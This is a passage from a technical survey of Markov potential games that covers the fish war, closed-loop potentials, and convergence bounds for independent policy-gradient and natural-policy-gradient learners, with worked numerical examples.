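The sum of utilities is no longer a potential, because each fisher's catch now depends on a stock that the other affects. Suppose both fishers catch 27.5% of the stock and one of them switches to its best reply, which is 0.55 × (1 − 0.275), or about 40%. Its discounted utility rises by 1.08. The other fisher keeps catching the same share of a smaller stock and loses 2.63, so the sum falls by 1.55. With fixed plans, the other fisher would have lost nothing.

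### Why not hold the fishers to a plan?

*Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2006) concludes, surprisingly, that the fishers do best when they know only the starting stock and worst when they observe the current stock. Whether they observe the current stock can determine whether the fish survive. For example, if the remaining stock grows by 15% each period and γ = 0.9, the stock grows by 3.5% per period under fixed plans and shrinks by 6% per period when the fishers react to it.

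Fishers can do better still if they also remember past behaviour. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) extends the fish war to this case. The fishers can agree on smaller catches and return permanently to the 71% equilibrium if anyone breaks the agreement. With the numbers used here, this threat is enough to sustain the joint optimum. A fisher who overfishes once gains 0.11 in utility, after allowing for the smaller stock, but then loses 0.93 from the punishment.

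Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could make fishers submit catch plans covering several years and hold them to those plans. In an open-loop equilibrium of a game without chance, no fisher can gain by departing from their plan while the others keep to theirs, even by reacting to the stock. The plans therefore remain an equilibrium when the agents may react.

However, there may not be enough fish left for a planned catch. Amir and Nannerup allow only combinations of catches that the stock can supply, so how much one fisher may catch depends on how much the other does. This rules out either fisher taking so much that the other's plan becomes impossible, but does not specify what would happen if one did.

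Even without a raid, fixed plans are fragile. If both fishers keep catching the planned 0.124 each, a small shortfall from the long-run stock of 0.45 grows by a factor of about 1/γ, or 1.11, per period at first and then faster. If the stock starts 1% below 0.45, after 25 periods there are not enough fish to cover the two catches. Amir and Nannerup acknowledge that their proposal depends on the stock being certain and on the fishers having no other way to affect each other, such as through prices.

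If each fisher planned to catch 27.5% of the stock, their catches would shrink if the stock fell short. But the fishers would then be reacting to the stock again, and each would prefer to catch 40% of it.

Amir and Nannerup also describe the open-loop equilibrium as subgame-perfect, meaning that it would still be an equilibrium if the game restarted from any state. This is true only of states on the planned path, where the fishers would choose the same catches again. Once the stock has left that path, the fixed catches are no longer an equilibrium because they don't suit the remaining stock.

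### A potential for agents who react

Finding closed-loop equilibria is hard because each agent chooses a whole function of the state. The traditional method is to guess a formula for the policies and check whether it satisfies the equilibrium conditions, as with the constant shares above, but a wrong guess yields no equilibrium. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* fixes the formula first and lets each agent choose only the numbers in it, $w_i$, such as a fisher's share or the weights of a neural network. The result is an equilibrium only in the sense that no agent gains by choosing other numbers for the same formula. According to the paper, a flexible formula, such as a large network, should come close to an equilibrium among all policies, but there is no proof of how close.

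To test for a potential, put the policies into the rewards, so that each reward $r_i$ depends on the state x and on all the agents' numbers w. The game has a potential if a single function J(x, w) satisfies, for every agent i,

$$\frac{\partial r_i}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial x},\qquad \frac{\partial r_i}{\partial w_i}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}.$$

The difference between $r_i$ and J then depends only on the other agents' numbers. It is therefore constant over time, and agent i cannot affect the discounted total of this difference, whatever the transitions are. Choosing w to maximise the discounted total of J is a single control problem, and its solution is an equilibrium. The paper states the conditions as equations between second derivatives, like the test for open-loop games, and recovers J by the same kind of integral along a path.

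The fish war with constant shares meets these conditions. Fisher i's reward is $\log w_i+\log x$, so both rewards have the same slope in the stock, 1/x. The common function is

$$J=\log w_1+\log w_2+\log x.$$

The sum of the two rewards contains log x twice, but J contains it only once. A planner who maximises J therefore gives the stock less weight than one who maximises the sum. Adding J up over time gives

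$$\Phi=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\log w_1+\log w_2+\frac{\gamma\eta}{1-\gamma\eta}\log(1-w_1-w_2)\right]+\frac{\log x_0}{1-\gamma\eta},$$

where $x_0$ is the starting stock. With the numbers above, the factor $\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma\eta)$ is 0.818. At the maximum, both shares equal w and 1/w = 0.818/(1 − 2w), which gives w = 35.5% again. So the closed-loop equilibrium also maximises a single function, but a different one from the sum of utilities.

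### Can the state be shared?

In the fish war, which the same paper works through in an appendix, both fishers react to and change one stock, and the game has a closed-loop potential. This is a counterexample to the paper's remark that a game has such a potential if and only if the agents' policies depend on separate parts of the state. That condition would exclude most shared resources.

This depends on the logarithm and on the constant shares. Each catch is a share times the stock, so its logarithm is a sum in which the stock adds the same amount to both rewards. The boats in the earlier example, whose payoff was the catch itself, failed the test because the value of more fish to a boat depended on its own effort.

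If the fishers can vary their shares with the stock, the game no longer has an exact potential. Suppose the stock starts at 0.35 and both fishers take 30%. Fisher 1 raises its share to 50%. Fisher 2 then switches to a cautious rule, taking 30% when the stock is at least 0.3 and 20% when it is lower. Fisher 1 then returns to 30%, and finally fisher 2 returns to a constant 30%. The gains to the fisher making each change are −0.56, −0.66, −2.42 and 0, which add up to −3.65 instead of the zero that an exact potential requires. Under the cautious rule, fisher 1's choices affect fisher 2's share, so that share is no longer part of a dummy term.

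*Towards An Analytical Framework for Dynamic Potential Games* (Guo and Zhang, 2023) makes the general point behind this example. The wider the range of policies open to the agents, the stricter the conditions for a potential, because the split into potential and dummy term has to hold for every combination of policies. Here the wider range removes the potential, but the 35.5% equilibrium is still an equilibrium, because if one fisher always takes a constant share, the other's best reply among all policies is also a constant share.

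Whether agents react to the state matters more in linear-quadratic games, a standard model in control engineering. The next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the agents' actions, and costs are quadratic. *On Linear Quadratic Potential Games* (Hosseinirad, Salizzoni and colleagues, 2023) analyses two agents who both push a single number up or down. If each agent bears its own effort cost and both bear the same state cost, the game has an open-loop potential equal to the state cost, counted once, plus both effort costs. Agent 1 cannot change agent 2's planned effort, so agent 2's effort cost is a dummy term that does not affect agent 1's choice.

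If agent 2's effort is instead proportional to the state, agent 1 changes the cost of that effort whenever it moves the state. Hosseinirad and colleagues proved that a potential then exists only if the agents' costs are identical after the first step, so each must bear the cost of both agents' effort. They note that earlier papers had claimed a closed-loop potential for games that have only an open-loop one. Guo and Zhang similarly showed that in continuous time, under a condition on how the actions affect the state, a linear-quadratic game is a Markov potential game only if all the agents have the same cost function. *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Hao and Shi, 2026) also treats exact potentials as restrictive when actions affect a common state, and uses approximate ones instead.

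Requiring equal slopes in every part of the state is too strict for phones with separate batteries, because the phones' rewards may not depend on each other's batteries in the same way. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* adds a looser test, in which J has to match agent i's reward only in the parts of the state that enter agent i's reward or policy. The difference between J and agent i's reward may then depend on the other agents' states.

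This looser test ignores the transitions, so it is misleading for the factory and the fishery, like the simpler open-loop test. It is reliable if no agent can affect the parts of the state that the test leaves out, directly or through the other agents' reactions. Phones meet this requirement if each one drains its own battery and sets its power from that battery alone.

### Learning to transmit when the channel is random

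An open-loop plan cannot adapt to random events, so the 2018 paper tested its method on the battery game with four users and added randomness. Each user's channel gain was a fixed maximum multiplied by a new random number between 0.5 and 1 in every period, and a unit of power drained a random amount of charge between 0.7 and 1.3 units. The potential had the same form as in the version without randomness. The game satisfies the looser test because each user's power depends on its own battery.

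Trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in each update, maximised the discounted potential. The policy was a neural network with three hidden layers of 32 units. The algorithm had no formula for the rewards or the batteries and learned from simulated play, using 4,000 steps per update.

For comparison, the experimenters drew 100 random sequences of channel gains and battery drains, each 100 periods long, and used a conventional solver on them. Solving one problem with the averages of the sequences gave a value of 33.19. Solving each sequence separately, with its whole future known, and averaging the results gave 34.90. The second figure estimates an upper bound, because no real policy can know the future. After 400 updates, the learned policy reached 32.34, which is 97.4% of the first figure and 92.7% of the second.

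These values measure the potential, so they limit what any user could gain by deviating. A user who raises its own value by changing its policy raises the potential by the same amount, and the potential cannot exceed its maximum. If the upper bound is accurate, no user could gain more than 34.90 − 32.34 = 2.56. The largest possible gain may be much smaller, since part of this gap is the advantage of knowing the future. The bound applies if each user looks only at its own battery. The experiment shows that a learning algorithm can solve the combined control problem without a model of it, but the users did not learn separately from their own rewards, because the training used one shared objective.

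### Drones that watch each other

*Learning Closed-Loop Parametric Nash Equilibria of Multi-Agent Collaborative Field Coverage* (Chen and Paternain, 2025) applies the same theory to drones with downward-facing cameras. Each drone's reward is the area it sees minus its overlaps with the other drones' views. The potential is the sum of all the drones' areas minus each pair's overlap, counted once. The difference between a drone's reward and the potential depends only on where the other drones are.

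Chen and Paternain trained a neural network to maximise this potential and compared it with an earlier method that computes a correlated equilibrium, in which a common signal can coordinate the agents' choices. With two drones on a grid of 7 × 7 × 4 cells, the new method trained more than ten times faster. With three drones, the earlier method took over 120 seconds for each training episode of 200 steps. The new method also worked with four drones on a larger grid, although its network scores joint actions, and four drones with six possible moves each have 6⁴ = 1,296 of them.

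The network also takes in the positions of all the drones, which creates a problem for the theory. If drone 2 chooses its moves by looking at drone 1, drone 1 can influence where drone 2 goes, and drone 2's coverage is no longer a dummy term for drone 1. Suppose one group of targets covers five units of area and another covers three. The potential is 8 whichever drone takes which group. But if drone 1, meant for the smaller group, hovers over the larger one and the joint policy then sends drone 2 to the smaller group, drone 1 ends up better off, so the joint policy is not an equilibrium.

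The potential is still valid if each drone's moves depend only on its own position, or if the drones commit to fixed routes. The drones moved deterministically in the simulations, so the best joint route from a given starting point is an open-loop equilibrium. A drone that moved to take over the larger group would find the other drone still there, and would lose its own group's area while their views overlapped.

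## Can agents that learn separately reach an equilibrium?

In the battery and drone experiments, a single algorithm trained all the agents' policies on a shared objective. In independent learning, each agent adjusts its own policy using only its observations of the state, its own actions and its own rewards. It does not need to know the potential, or even how many other agents there are.

### Why independent learning usually fails

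An agent can solve its own decision process with standard methods only while the other agents' policies stay fixed, and here the others are learning too. Leonardos and colleagues point out that each agent still treats its environment as fixed, which makes independent learning hard to analyse in general. In *Gradient play in stochastic games*, Zhang, Ren and Li note that a lone learner can reuse observations it made under its old policies, but an agent among other learners needs fresh observations whenever the others change their policies.

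Agents that learn separately can fail to reach an equilibrium in matching pennies, where the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Let x be the probability that agent 1, who wants the picks to match, chooses heads, and let y be the same probability for agent 2, who wants them to differ. Each agent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises its own expected payoff. With a step size of 0.1, x changes by 0.1(2y − 1) and y by −0.1(2x − 1). The pair (x, y) circles the equilibrium without ever settling, and its distance from the equilibrium grows by 2% per step until a probability reaches 0 or 1.

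The agents' gradients in this game do not together form the gradient of a single function, so the agents have no common function to increase. Zhang, Ren and Li identify this as a main obstacle to convergence in general Markov games.

### Hardness in general Markov games

In every game without states, simple, fast algorithms let agents that learn separately approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a looser requirement than Nash equilibrium. It is a probability distribution over joint actions from which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. The agents' average behaviour approaches such an equilibrium if every agent's average regret shrinks to zero. An agent's regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned it in hindsight and what it actually earned.

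Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can give every agent vanishing regret when the agents learn separately in Markov games with a fixed number of steps per episode, assuming that the hardest problems in PPAD have no polynomial-time solution. This holds for two agents whose policies depend only on the current state and step and, under a slightly stronger assumption, for three agents whose policies may also depend on the history of the episode. If the agents do not know the rules of the game, the number of episodes they need to achieve vanishing regret grows exponentially with the number of agents, and this result requires no unproven assumption.

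A central computer would not help. In each episode, the agents randomise independently of one another, so a polynomial number of episodes produces a mixture of only polynomially many such joint policies. Foster and colleagues showed how to turn any two-agent game without states into a Markov game in which a low-regret mixture of this kind yields an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game. Finding such an equilibrium is already hard, so finding the mixture must be hard too, even for a central computer.

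These results measure regret against every alternative policy, including those that react to the history of the episode. If the alternatives may depend only on the current state and step, an independent algorithm with vanishing regret exists. In V-learning, the agents learn separately and then use shared random numbers to combine their policies into a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) notes that the positive results for general Markov games typically rely on such coordination or on processing after learning.

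### Independent policy gradient

In a Markov potential game, a very simple method reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium without any coordination. Agent i stores a table of probabilities $\pi_i(a\mid s)$, one for each action in each state. All agents then repeat these steps at the same time:

1. Agent i works out the slope of its value $V_i$ in each of its own probabilities, with the other agents' policies held at their current settings.
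2. It adds η times each slope to the corresponding probability. The number η is the step size.
3. The results may be negative or fail to add up to one, so the agent replaces them in each state with the closest valid probabilities. This is called a projection.

As a formula, the update is

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(\pi_i+\eta\,\nabla_{\pi_i}V_i(\pi)\big).$$

The slope for action a in state s is

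$$\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial \pi_i(a\mid s)}=\frac{d^{\pi}(s)\,Q_i(s,a)}{1-\gamma}.$$

As before, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value to agent $i$ of playing action $a$ once in state $s$ and then returning to the current policy. The weight $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the share of discounted time that the game spends in state $s$, so an agent learns slowly in states the game seldom visits.

Suppose an agent has probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in some state, and the second step changes them to 0.8, 0.4 and −0.1. The projection subtracts 0.1 from each and replaces the negative result with zero, which gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Adding the same amount to every slope in a state would make no difference, because the projection would subtract it.

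### Why it works with a potential

Leonardos and colleagues proved that this method reaches an approximate equilibrium in every Markov potential game. Their proof has four steps.

**Each agent already follows the potential.** An agent's value is the potential Φ plus a dummy term that its own policy cannot affect. The dummy term has no slope in the agent's own probabilities, so

$$\nabla_{\pi_i}V_i(\pi)=\nabla_{\pi_i}\Phi(\pi).$$

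An agent that calculates the slopes of its own value has calculated its part of the slopes of Φ, without knowing what Φ is.

**Projecting each agent's policy separately is the same as projecting the joint policy.** The squared distance between two joint policies is the sum of the squared distances between the individual agents' policies, so the closest valid joint policy consists of each agent's closest valid policy. Together, the agents' separate updates are exactly one step of projected gradient ascent on the potential function Φ.

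**The potential is smooth.** Each agent calculates its slopes as if the others were standing still, but they all move at once. In the one-shot game with two links, any one of three users on link A would gain by moving to B, but if all three move, Rosenthal's potential worsens from 6 to 12. Small steps avoid this if the slopes do not change too quickly. Let n be the number of agents and A the largest number of actions that any agent has. Leonardos and colleagues proved that when the joint policy moves by some distance, the slopes of Φ change by at most β times that distance, where

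$$\beta=\frac{2n\gamma A}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

With a step size of η = 1/β, each joint step raises Φ by at least G²/(2β), where G is the distance the joint policy moves in that step, divided by η. Because Φ is bounded, G must eventually become small, which means the agents have reached a point where Φ is nearly flat in every direction open to them.

**A nearly flat point is nearly an equilibrium.** A function can be flat far from its maximum, so this step relies on a property called gradient domination, which an agent's value has when the other policies are fixed. To see why, suppose agent i switches from its policy π to the best policy π\*. Its total gain is an average, over the states that π\* visits, of how much better the actions of π\* are than those of π. The slopes at π contain the same improvements, but weighted by the states that π visits. So the possible gain can be large while the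 slopes are small only if π\* often visits states that π rarely visits.

The distribution mismatch coefficient D limits how much can hide. Let μ be the distribution of starting states, which must give every state a positive probability. Let $d_\mu^\pi(s)$ be the share of discounted time that the game spends in s under joint policy π when it starts from μ. Then

$$D=\max_{\pi}\max_{s}\frac{d_\mu^{\pi}(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

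No policy can make a state more than D times as common as it is at the start, and π spends at least (1 − γ)μ(s) of its time in each state. The two weightings therefore differ by a factor of at most D/(1 − γ), which gives

$$\Phi(\pi^*)-\Phi(\pi)\le\frac{D}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{\pi_i'}\,(\pi_i'-\pi_i)\cdot\nabla_{\pi_i}\Phi(\pi).$$

If Φ is nearly flat, the right side of the inequality is small for every agent, so no agent can gain much by deviating alone. The inequality covers only deviations by a single agent, so the method can stop at an equilibrium that does not maximise Φ.

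### The bound and its size

To state the theorem, let S be the number of states and $\Phi_{\max}$ the highest value of the potential, measured from a lowest value of zero. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. If all the agents use the step size

$$\eta=\frac{(1-\gamma)^3}{2n\gamma A},$$

then, whatever policies they start with, at least one of the joint policies in the first

$$T=\frac{16\,n\,\gamma\,D^2\,S\,A\,\Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\epsilon^2}$$

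steps is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

With eight agents, four actions each, two states, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the step size is 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and the bound is 1.01 × 10¹⁵ steps. This assumes that D is 1, its lowest possible value, and that $\Phi_{\max}$ is 1, although values can reach 100 when rewards reach 1. A computer performing a million steps per second would need 32 years to complete them.

Most of this comes from the factor $(1-\gamma)^5$. With γ = 0.9, the bound would be about 9 billion steps. The number of agents matters much less, because the bound grows only in proportion to n. Zhang, Ren and Li proved a similar bound that grows with the sum of the agents' numbers of actions, which is 32 here. The corresponding bound for one planner who chooses among joint actions grows with the product of those numbers, which is 65,536. But the planner's method finds the best joint policy, while the separate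 learners are only guaranteed to find an equilibrium.

The theorem guarantees that some policy reached during learning is close to an equilibrium, but the agents may not know which one. Zhang, Ren and Li partly solved this problem. They proved that the largest gain any agent could get by changing only its own policy tends to zero as learning continues, and that the average of its square over enough steps is at most ε². A policy picked at random from those steps is therefore an equilibrium to within about 1.7ε with probability at least two thirds.

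These bounds describe the worst case, so learning may be much faster in practice. However, *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) reports that the plain method can converge very slowly, and that a variant, the natural policy gradient, was faster in two experimental settings.

### Learning from samples

Real agents cannot calculate exact slopes, because these depend on the other agents' policies and on the transition probabilities. In the second version of the method, agents estimate the slopes by playing. After each period, play continues with probability γ and otherwise stops, so with γ = 0.99 an episode lasts 100 periods on average. The chance that play reaches period t equals the discount factor for that period, so an agent's total undiscounted reward in an episode is, on average, its discounted value. Its estimate of the slopes is

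$$\hat\nabla_i=\Big(\sum_{k}r_{i,k}\Big)\Big(\sum_{k}\nabla\log\pi_i(a_k\mid s_k)\Big),$$

where $r_{i,k}$, $a_k$ and $s_k$ are the agent's reward, its action and the state in period k. The estimate raises the probabilities of actions that came before high rewards, and is correct on average.

Rare actions can make the gradient estimate very large, because the estimate includes the slope of the logarithm of the action's probability, which is one divided by that probability. When an agent picks an action that it plays with probability 0.001, this multiplies the estimate by 1,000. Leonardos and colleagues therefore make every agent act uniformly at random a small fraction α of the time. This keeps each action's probability at or above α divided by the number of actions, which limits the variance of the estimate.

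With α = ε², they prove that the agents reach an ε-Nash equilibrium, on average, within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁶. Halving ε multiplies this bound by 64, compared with 4 with exact slopes. The bound's other factors are less reliable. For the eight agents above, it gives about 8 million steps, far fewer than the 10¹⁵ for agents who know the exact slopes. The proof applies a threshold meant for G, the distance moved divided by the step size, to the distance itself. Correcting this error leaves the power of ε unchanged but makes the bound much larger when γ is close to 1.

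Zhang, Ren and Li object that unbiased estimates are hard to obtain in general. In their version, all agents keep their policies fixed for many periods while each estimates the decision process it currently faces, and then they all update at once. This keeps the environment fixed while the agents measure it, but requires them to follow a common timetable. The number of samples is again proportional to 1/ε⁶. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) still describes guarantees for a limited learning time as considerably harder to obtain when the learning is genuinely independent, even in games with a potential.

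### An experiment with crowds

Leonardos and colleagues tested the method on a game with eight agents, four facilities and two states. In the safe state, each agent picks facility A, B, C or D and receives the number of agents there times a weight. The weights increase from A to D, so agents earn the most when they all gather at D. If more than four agents pick the same facility, the game moves to the distancing state, where the rewards are the same minus a large constant c. The game returns to the safe state only when there are exactly two agents at each facility.

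Each agent estimated its slopes from batches of 20 episodes of 20 periods, with γ = 0.99. The step size was 0.0001, more than 6,000 times the theorem's. In all ten runs, the agents reached an equilibrium in which four pick C and four pick D in the safe state, and two pick each facility in the distancing state. An agent that moved from C to D in the safe state would benefit from the larger crowd for one period, but it would be the fifth agent there and would trigger the penalty. In the distancing state, an agent that left A for a better facility would prolong the penalty by a period.

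The outcome was the same when each agent had its own random step size between 0.00005 and 0.0005. With a step size of 0.001, learning did not consistently converge. The agents also reached an equilibrium in a larger game with 16 agents and five facilities, and when the state sometimes changed at random.

These results would support the theorem more directly if the game had a potential, but it meets neither of the two conditions that guarantee one. The agents affect the transitions, since crowding changes the state, and they can change the discounted totals of their own dummy terms. In both states, agent i's dummy term is minus the Rosenthal sum for the other seven agents, which depends on how those agents spread out. They spread out differently in the two states, so an agent that triggers the distancing state changes its own dummy term.

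A game that fails both conditions can still have a potential, so the test needs a loop of policy changes. Suppose that in the safe state three agents always pick C, three always pick D, and agents i and j each pick C or D. If i and j pick the same facility, that facility has five agents and the game moves to the distancing state. There, the other six agents pick D, i picks A and j picks B, so the penalty never ends. The table gives the values of i and j starting from the safe state, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, c = 10 and γ = 0.99.

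| Picks of i and j in the safe state | Value of i | Value of j |
|---|---|---|
| C and C | −876 | −777 |
| D and C | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| D and D | −871 | −772 |
| C and D | 1,200 | 1,600 |

The gains to the agents that move, in order down the table and back to the top, are 2,476, −1,972, 2,071 and −2,377. They add up to 198 instead of zero, so the game has no exact potential. In general, the sum is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the difference between the weights of B and A, and does not depend on c. The sum isn't zero because i and j both decide whether the game gets stuck in the distancing state but lose different amounts when it does.

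A weighted potential is also impossible. The loop would balance if i's gains counted slightly less than j's, but if i and j swapped places in the distancing state, i's gains would have to count slightly more. Leonardos and colleagues also ran a variant in which the penalty differs between facilities, as an example of a game that may lack an exact potential. Learning took longer to converge but reached the same equilibrium. Their basic game already lacks an exact potential, so the method reached equilibrium in both experiments even though their convergence rate applies to neither game.

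### Which equilibria attract the learners

Most of these games have many equilibria, and the theorem does not specify which one the agents will reach. Zhang, Ren and Li answered this for two types of equilibrium. One is the strict equilibrium, in which any agent that changes its policy alone does worse. Every strict equilibrium is pure, and gradient learners that start close enough to one reach it exactly in a finite number of steps, even in Markov games without a potential. This happens because the probability of each agent's equilibrium action rises by at least a fixed amount per step until it is one. The set of starting points guaranteed to lead to the equilibrium is larger when the other actions are much worse.

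Zhang, Ren and Li illustrated this with a version of their repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the state's record of cooperation is sometimes wrong. In one strict equilibrium, both agents cooperate only when the state records cooperation. The agents started with a random probability, between 0.6 and 1, of cooperating when the state recorded cooperation, and always betrayed when it did not. With γ = 0.95, 48% of runs converged to the cooperative equilibrium when the state was wrong 10% of the time, 66% when it was wrong 5% of the time, and 77% when it was wrong 1% of the time. An agent loses more by betraying when the record is more accurate, so the learners converge to cooperation from a wider range of starting policies.

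In a fully mixed equilibrium, every agent plays every action with positive probability in every state. If the potential Φ of a Markov potential game is not constant, every such equilibrium is a saddle point of Φ. Some nearby joint policies have a higher potential, and learners that start at one of these policies move away from the equilibrium because their steps never lower Φ.

The one-shot game with two links has an equilibrium of this type, in which each user picks link A with probability 5/6. If all three users start with the same probability, they approach this equilibrium because their probabilities change by the same amount at each step. But with a step size of 0.1, any difference between their probabilities grows by 15% per step. If user 1 starts one percentage point below the other two, then after about 40 steps it always picks B and the others always pick A, which is the best split.

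The learners do not always reach the best equilibrium, however. Zhang, Ren and Li tested a game in which two agents each join one of two networks. Each agent receives 2 if both are in network 1, 1 if both are in network 2, and nothing if they are in different networks. The game has at least one fully mixed equilibrium and 13 strict ones. Agents that started near the mixed equilibrium moved away from it. From other starting points, they reached different strict equilibria with different total rewards. Their shared reward rose at every step, but the most that either agent could gain by changing only its own strategy sometimes grew before it shrank to zero.

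Many equilibria are neither strict nor fully mixed, because agents may randomise only in some states or be indifferent between two actions. For games without states, researchers have proved that some learning methods end at a pure equilibrium from almost every starting point. Leonardos and colleagues leave open whether this also holds for Markov potential games.

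## How fast are the learning methods, and how little information do they need?

The basic policy gradient method has weak guarantees. Its bound is about 10¹⁵ steps in the eight-agent example and grows as 1/ε⁶ when agents learn from play. Later methods improve these bounds by changing the update, letting agents take turns, or using samples more efficiently. Many methods assume that an oracle gives each agent its exact Q-values, while others use only the rewards the agent receives.

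Most of the guarantees concern the Nash regret. After each of T updates, take the largest gain that any agent could get by changing only its own policy. The Nash regret is the average of these gains:

$$\text{Nash regret}(T)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i\max_{\pi_i'}\Big(V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}^{(t)}}-V_i^{\pi^{(t)}}\Big).$$

If the average Nash regret over T updates is at most ε, at least one of the T joint policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium. Some researchers report the sum instead. If the sum grows as T^(4/5), the average falls as T^(−1/5), so the agents need a number of updates proportional to 1/ε⁵ to bring the average down to ε. Ordinary regret compares an agent with the single policy that would have done best over the whole run, while Nash regret compares it with a new best response at every update.

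### Rarely visited states

The basic method learns slowly in rarely visited states because each slope contains the share of discounted time that the game spends in the state. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* removes this factor:

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)=\mathrm{Proj}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)+\eta\,Q_i(s,\cdot)\big).$$

With exact Q-values, the policy now changes as quickly in rare states as in common ones. However, the joint update is no longer a gradient step on the potential Φ, so the earlier proof doesn't apply. The new proof instead compares the rise in Φ when several agents change together with the gains they would get by changing separately. The resulting bound on the number of updates is proportional to

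$$\frac{\min(D,S)^4\,A\,n\,C}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\epsilon^2},$$

where D is the distribution mismatch coefficient, S the number of states, A the number of actions per agent, n the number of agents and C the range of the potential.

Because S does not appear as a separate factor, the bound can hold even with infinitely many states. If the agents cannot affect the transitions and the game starts from its long-run distribution, D is 1 for any number of states. But D often grows with S. If the starting state is uniformly random and some joint policy can keep the game in one state almost all the time, D is close to S. The new bound then grows as S⁴, and the older one, which contains D²S, grows as S³. Ignoring the other factors, the new bound is better only when D is below √S.

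A table of Q-values is impractical when there are many states, so the same paper lets each agent approximate its Q-values by a weighted sum of d known features of the state and its own action. In each round of play, an agent picks a random period, records the state and its action, and adds up its rewards over a random number of periods from there. The random lengths make this sum equal the true Q-value on average. A linear regression on many such records then estimates the d weights. If the true Q-values are exactly linear in the features, the agents need a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε⁵. A table is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair.

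### Multiplying probabilities

Natural policy gradient changes how an agent measures the size of a step. Under the softmax rule, the agent stores a score for each action and plays actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. This avoids the projection, but an ordinary gradient step then changes each score in proportion to the action's probability, so an agent that plays its best action with probability 0.001 hardly learns about it. The slope is zero when the probability is zero, so ordinary softmax learning stops at every deterministic joint policy, even one that isn't an equilibrium.

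Natural policy gradient measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the scores. This cancels the agent's own action probability and the share of time spent in the state, and leaves a simple rule:

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_i(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q_i(s,a)}}{\sum_b\pi_i(b\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q_i(s,b)}}.$$

Suppose each of the three users in the one-shot game picks link A with probability 1/2. A user then expects to wait 2 minutes on A and 4 on B. With η = 0.5, one update multiplies the odds of picking A by e^(0.5 × 2) ≈ 2.72, which raises the probability from 50% to 73%. When all three users pick A with probability 73%, the expected waits differ by only 0.61 minutes, so the next update raises the probability only to 79%.

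In 2021 Roy Fox and co-authors proved that independent agents who use this update converge to an equilibrium if the stationary policies, where learning stops, are isolated from one another, but they gave no rate. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play* (2022), Zhang, Mei and colleagues proved that the most any agent could gain by changing only its own policy is, on average, at most proportional to 1/√K after K updates. Their bound is also inversely proportional to c, the smallest total probability that any agent gives to its currently best actions in any state during learning.

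The constant c can be arbitrarily small. An agent that plays its best action with probability one in a million gains almost nothing from the next update, although it could gain a lot by switching to that action completely. If the other agents' policies stayed fixed, its odds of playing that action would grow exponentially and the slow phase would soon end. But the others are learning too and may change which action is best, so the proof uses the smallest c for every update.

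Adding a log barrier to each agent's objective removes c from the bound. The barrier is a small weight λ times the average logarithm of the agent's action probabilities, which falls without limit as any probability approaches zero. This keeps every action in use, but the learners settle near an equilibrium rather than at one. Chen and colleagues show that the remaining gap is at most 2λM, where M is the largest factor by which the time spent in a state can differ between two joint policies.

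### From 1/√K to 1/K

For a single agent, natural policy gradient closes the gap at a rate of 1/K. Sun and colleagues proved the same rate for Markov potential games. In most earlier proofs, each update raises Φ by at least a constant times the square of the gap. Since Φ is bounded, the squared gaps have a bounded sum, so the average gap is at most proportional to 1/√K. In their proof, each update raises Φ by at least a constant times the gap itself. The gaps then have a bounded sum, so their average is at most proportional to 1/K.

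The constant depends on how clearly an agent's best action beats the next best. Suppose an agent has two actions in a one-state game, plays the better one with probability c, and would earn δ more from it than from the other. One update realises the following fraction of the gain from a complete switch:

$$\frac{x}{1+x},\qquad x=c\,\big(e^{\eta\delta}-1\big).$$

With c = 0.1 and η = 0.1, this is about 1% if δ is 1, but only about 0.01% if δ is 0.01. Sun and colleagues prove that the formula is a lower limit with more actions and agents too, if c and δ are the smallest values that occur. Their name for δ is the suboptimality gap. For K updates of a one-state game with rewards between 0 and 1, they obtain

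$$\text{average gap}\le\frac{2\phi_{\max}}{K}\left(1+\frac{2\sqrt n}{c\,\delta}\right),$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest value of the potential. The version for changing states adds factors for the discount rate and for how seldom the game visits its rarest state.

Since δ may be tiny early on, Sun and colleagues also prove a version that only requires δ to approach a positive limit as learning continues. The 1/K rate then starts after some finite number of updates, which the theorem doesn't specify.

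In the one-shot game, the equilibrium with two users on A and one on B satisfies this requirement. A user on A would wait 2 minutes longer on B, and the user on B would wait 1 minute longer on A, so δ approaches 1 minute. If all three users start with the same probability of choosing A, they approach the mixed equilibrium, where that probability is 5/6, both links are equally good and δ approaches 0. A vanishing δ weakens the proof's guarantee but does not necessarily slow learning. With η = 0.5, the users' distance from 5/6 still falls by about 42% per update near the equilibrium.

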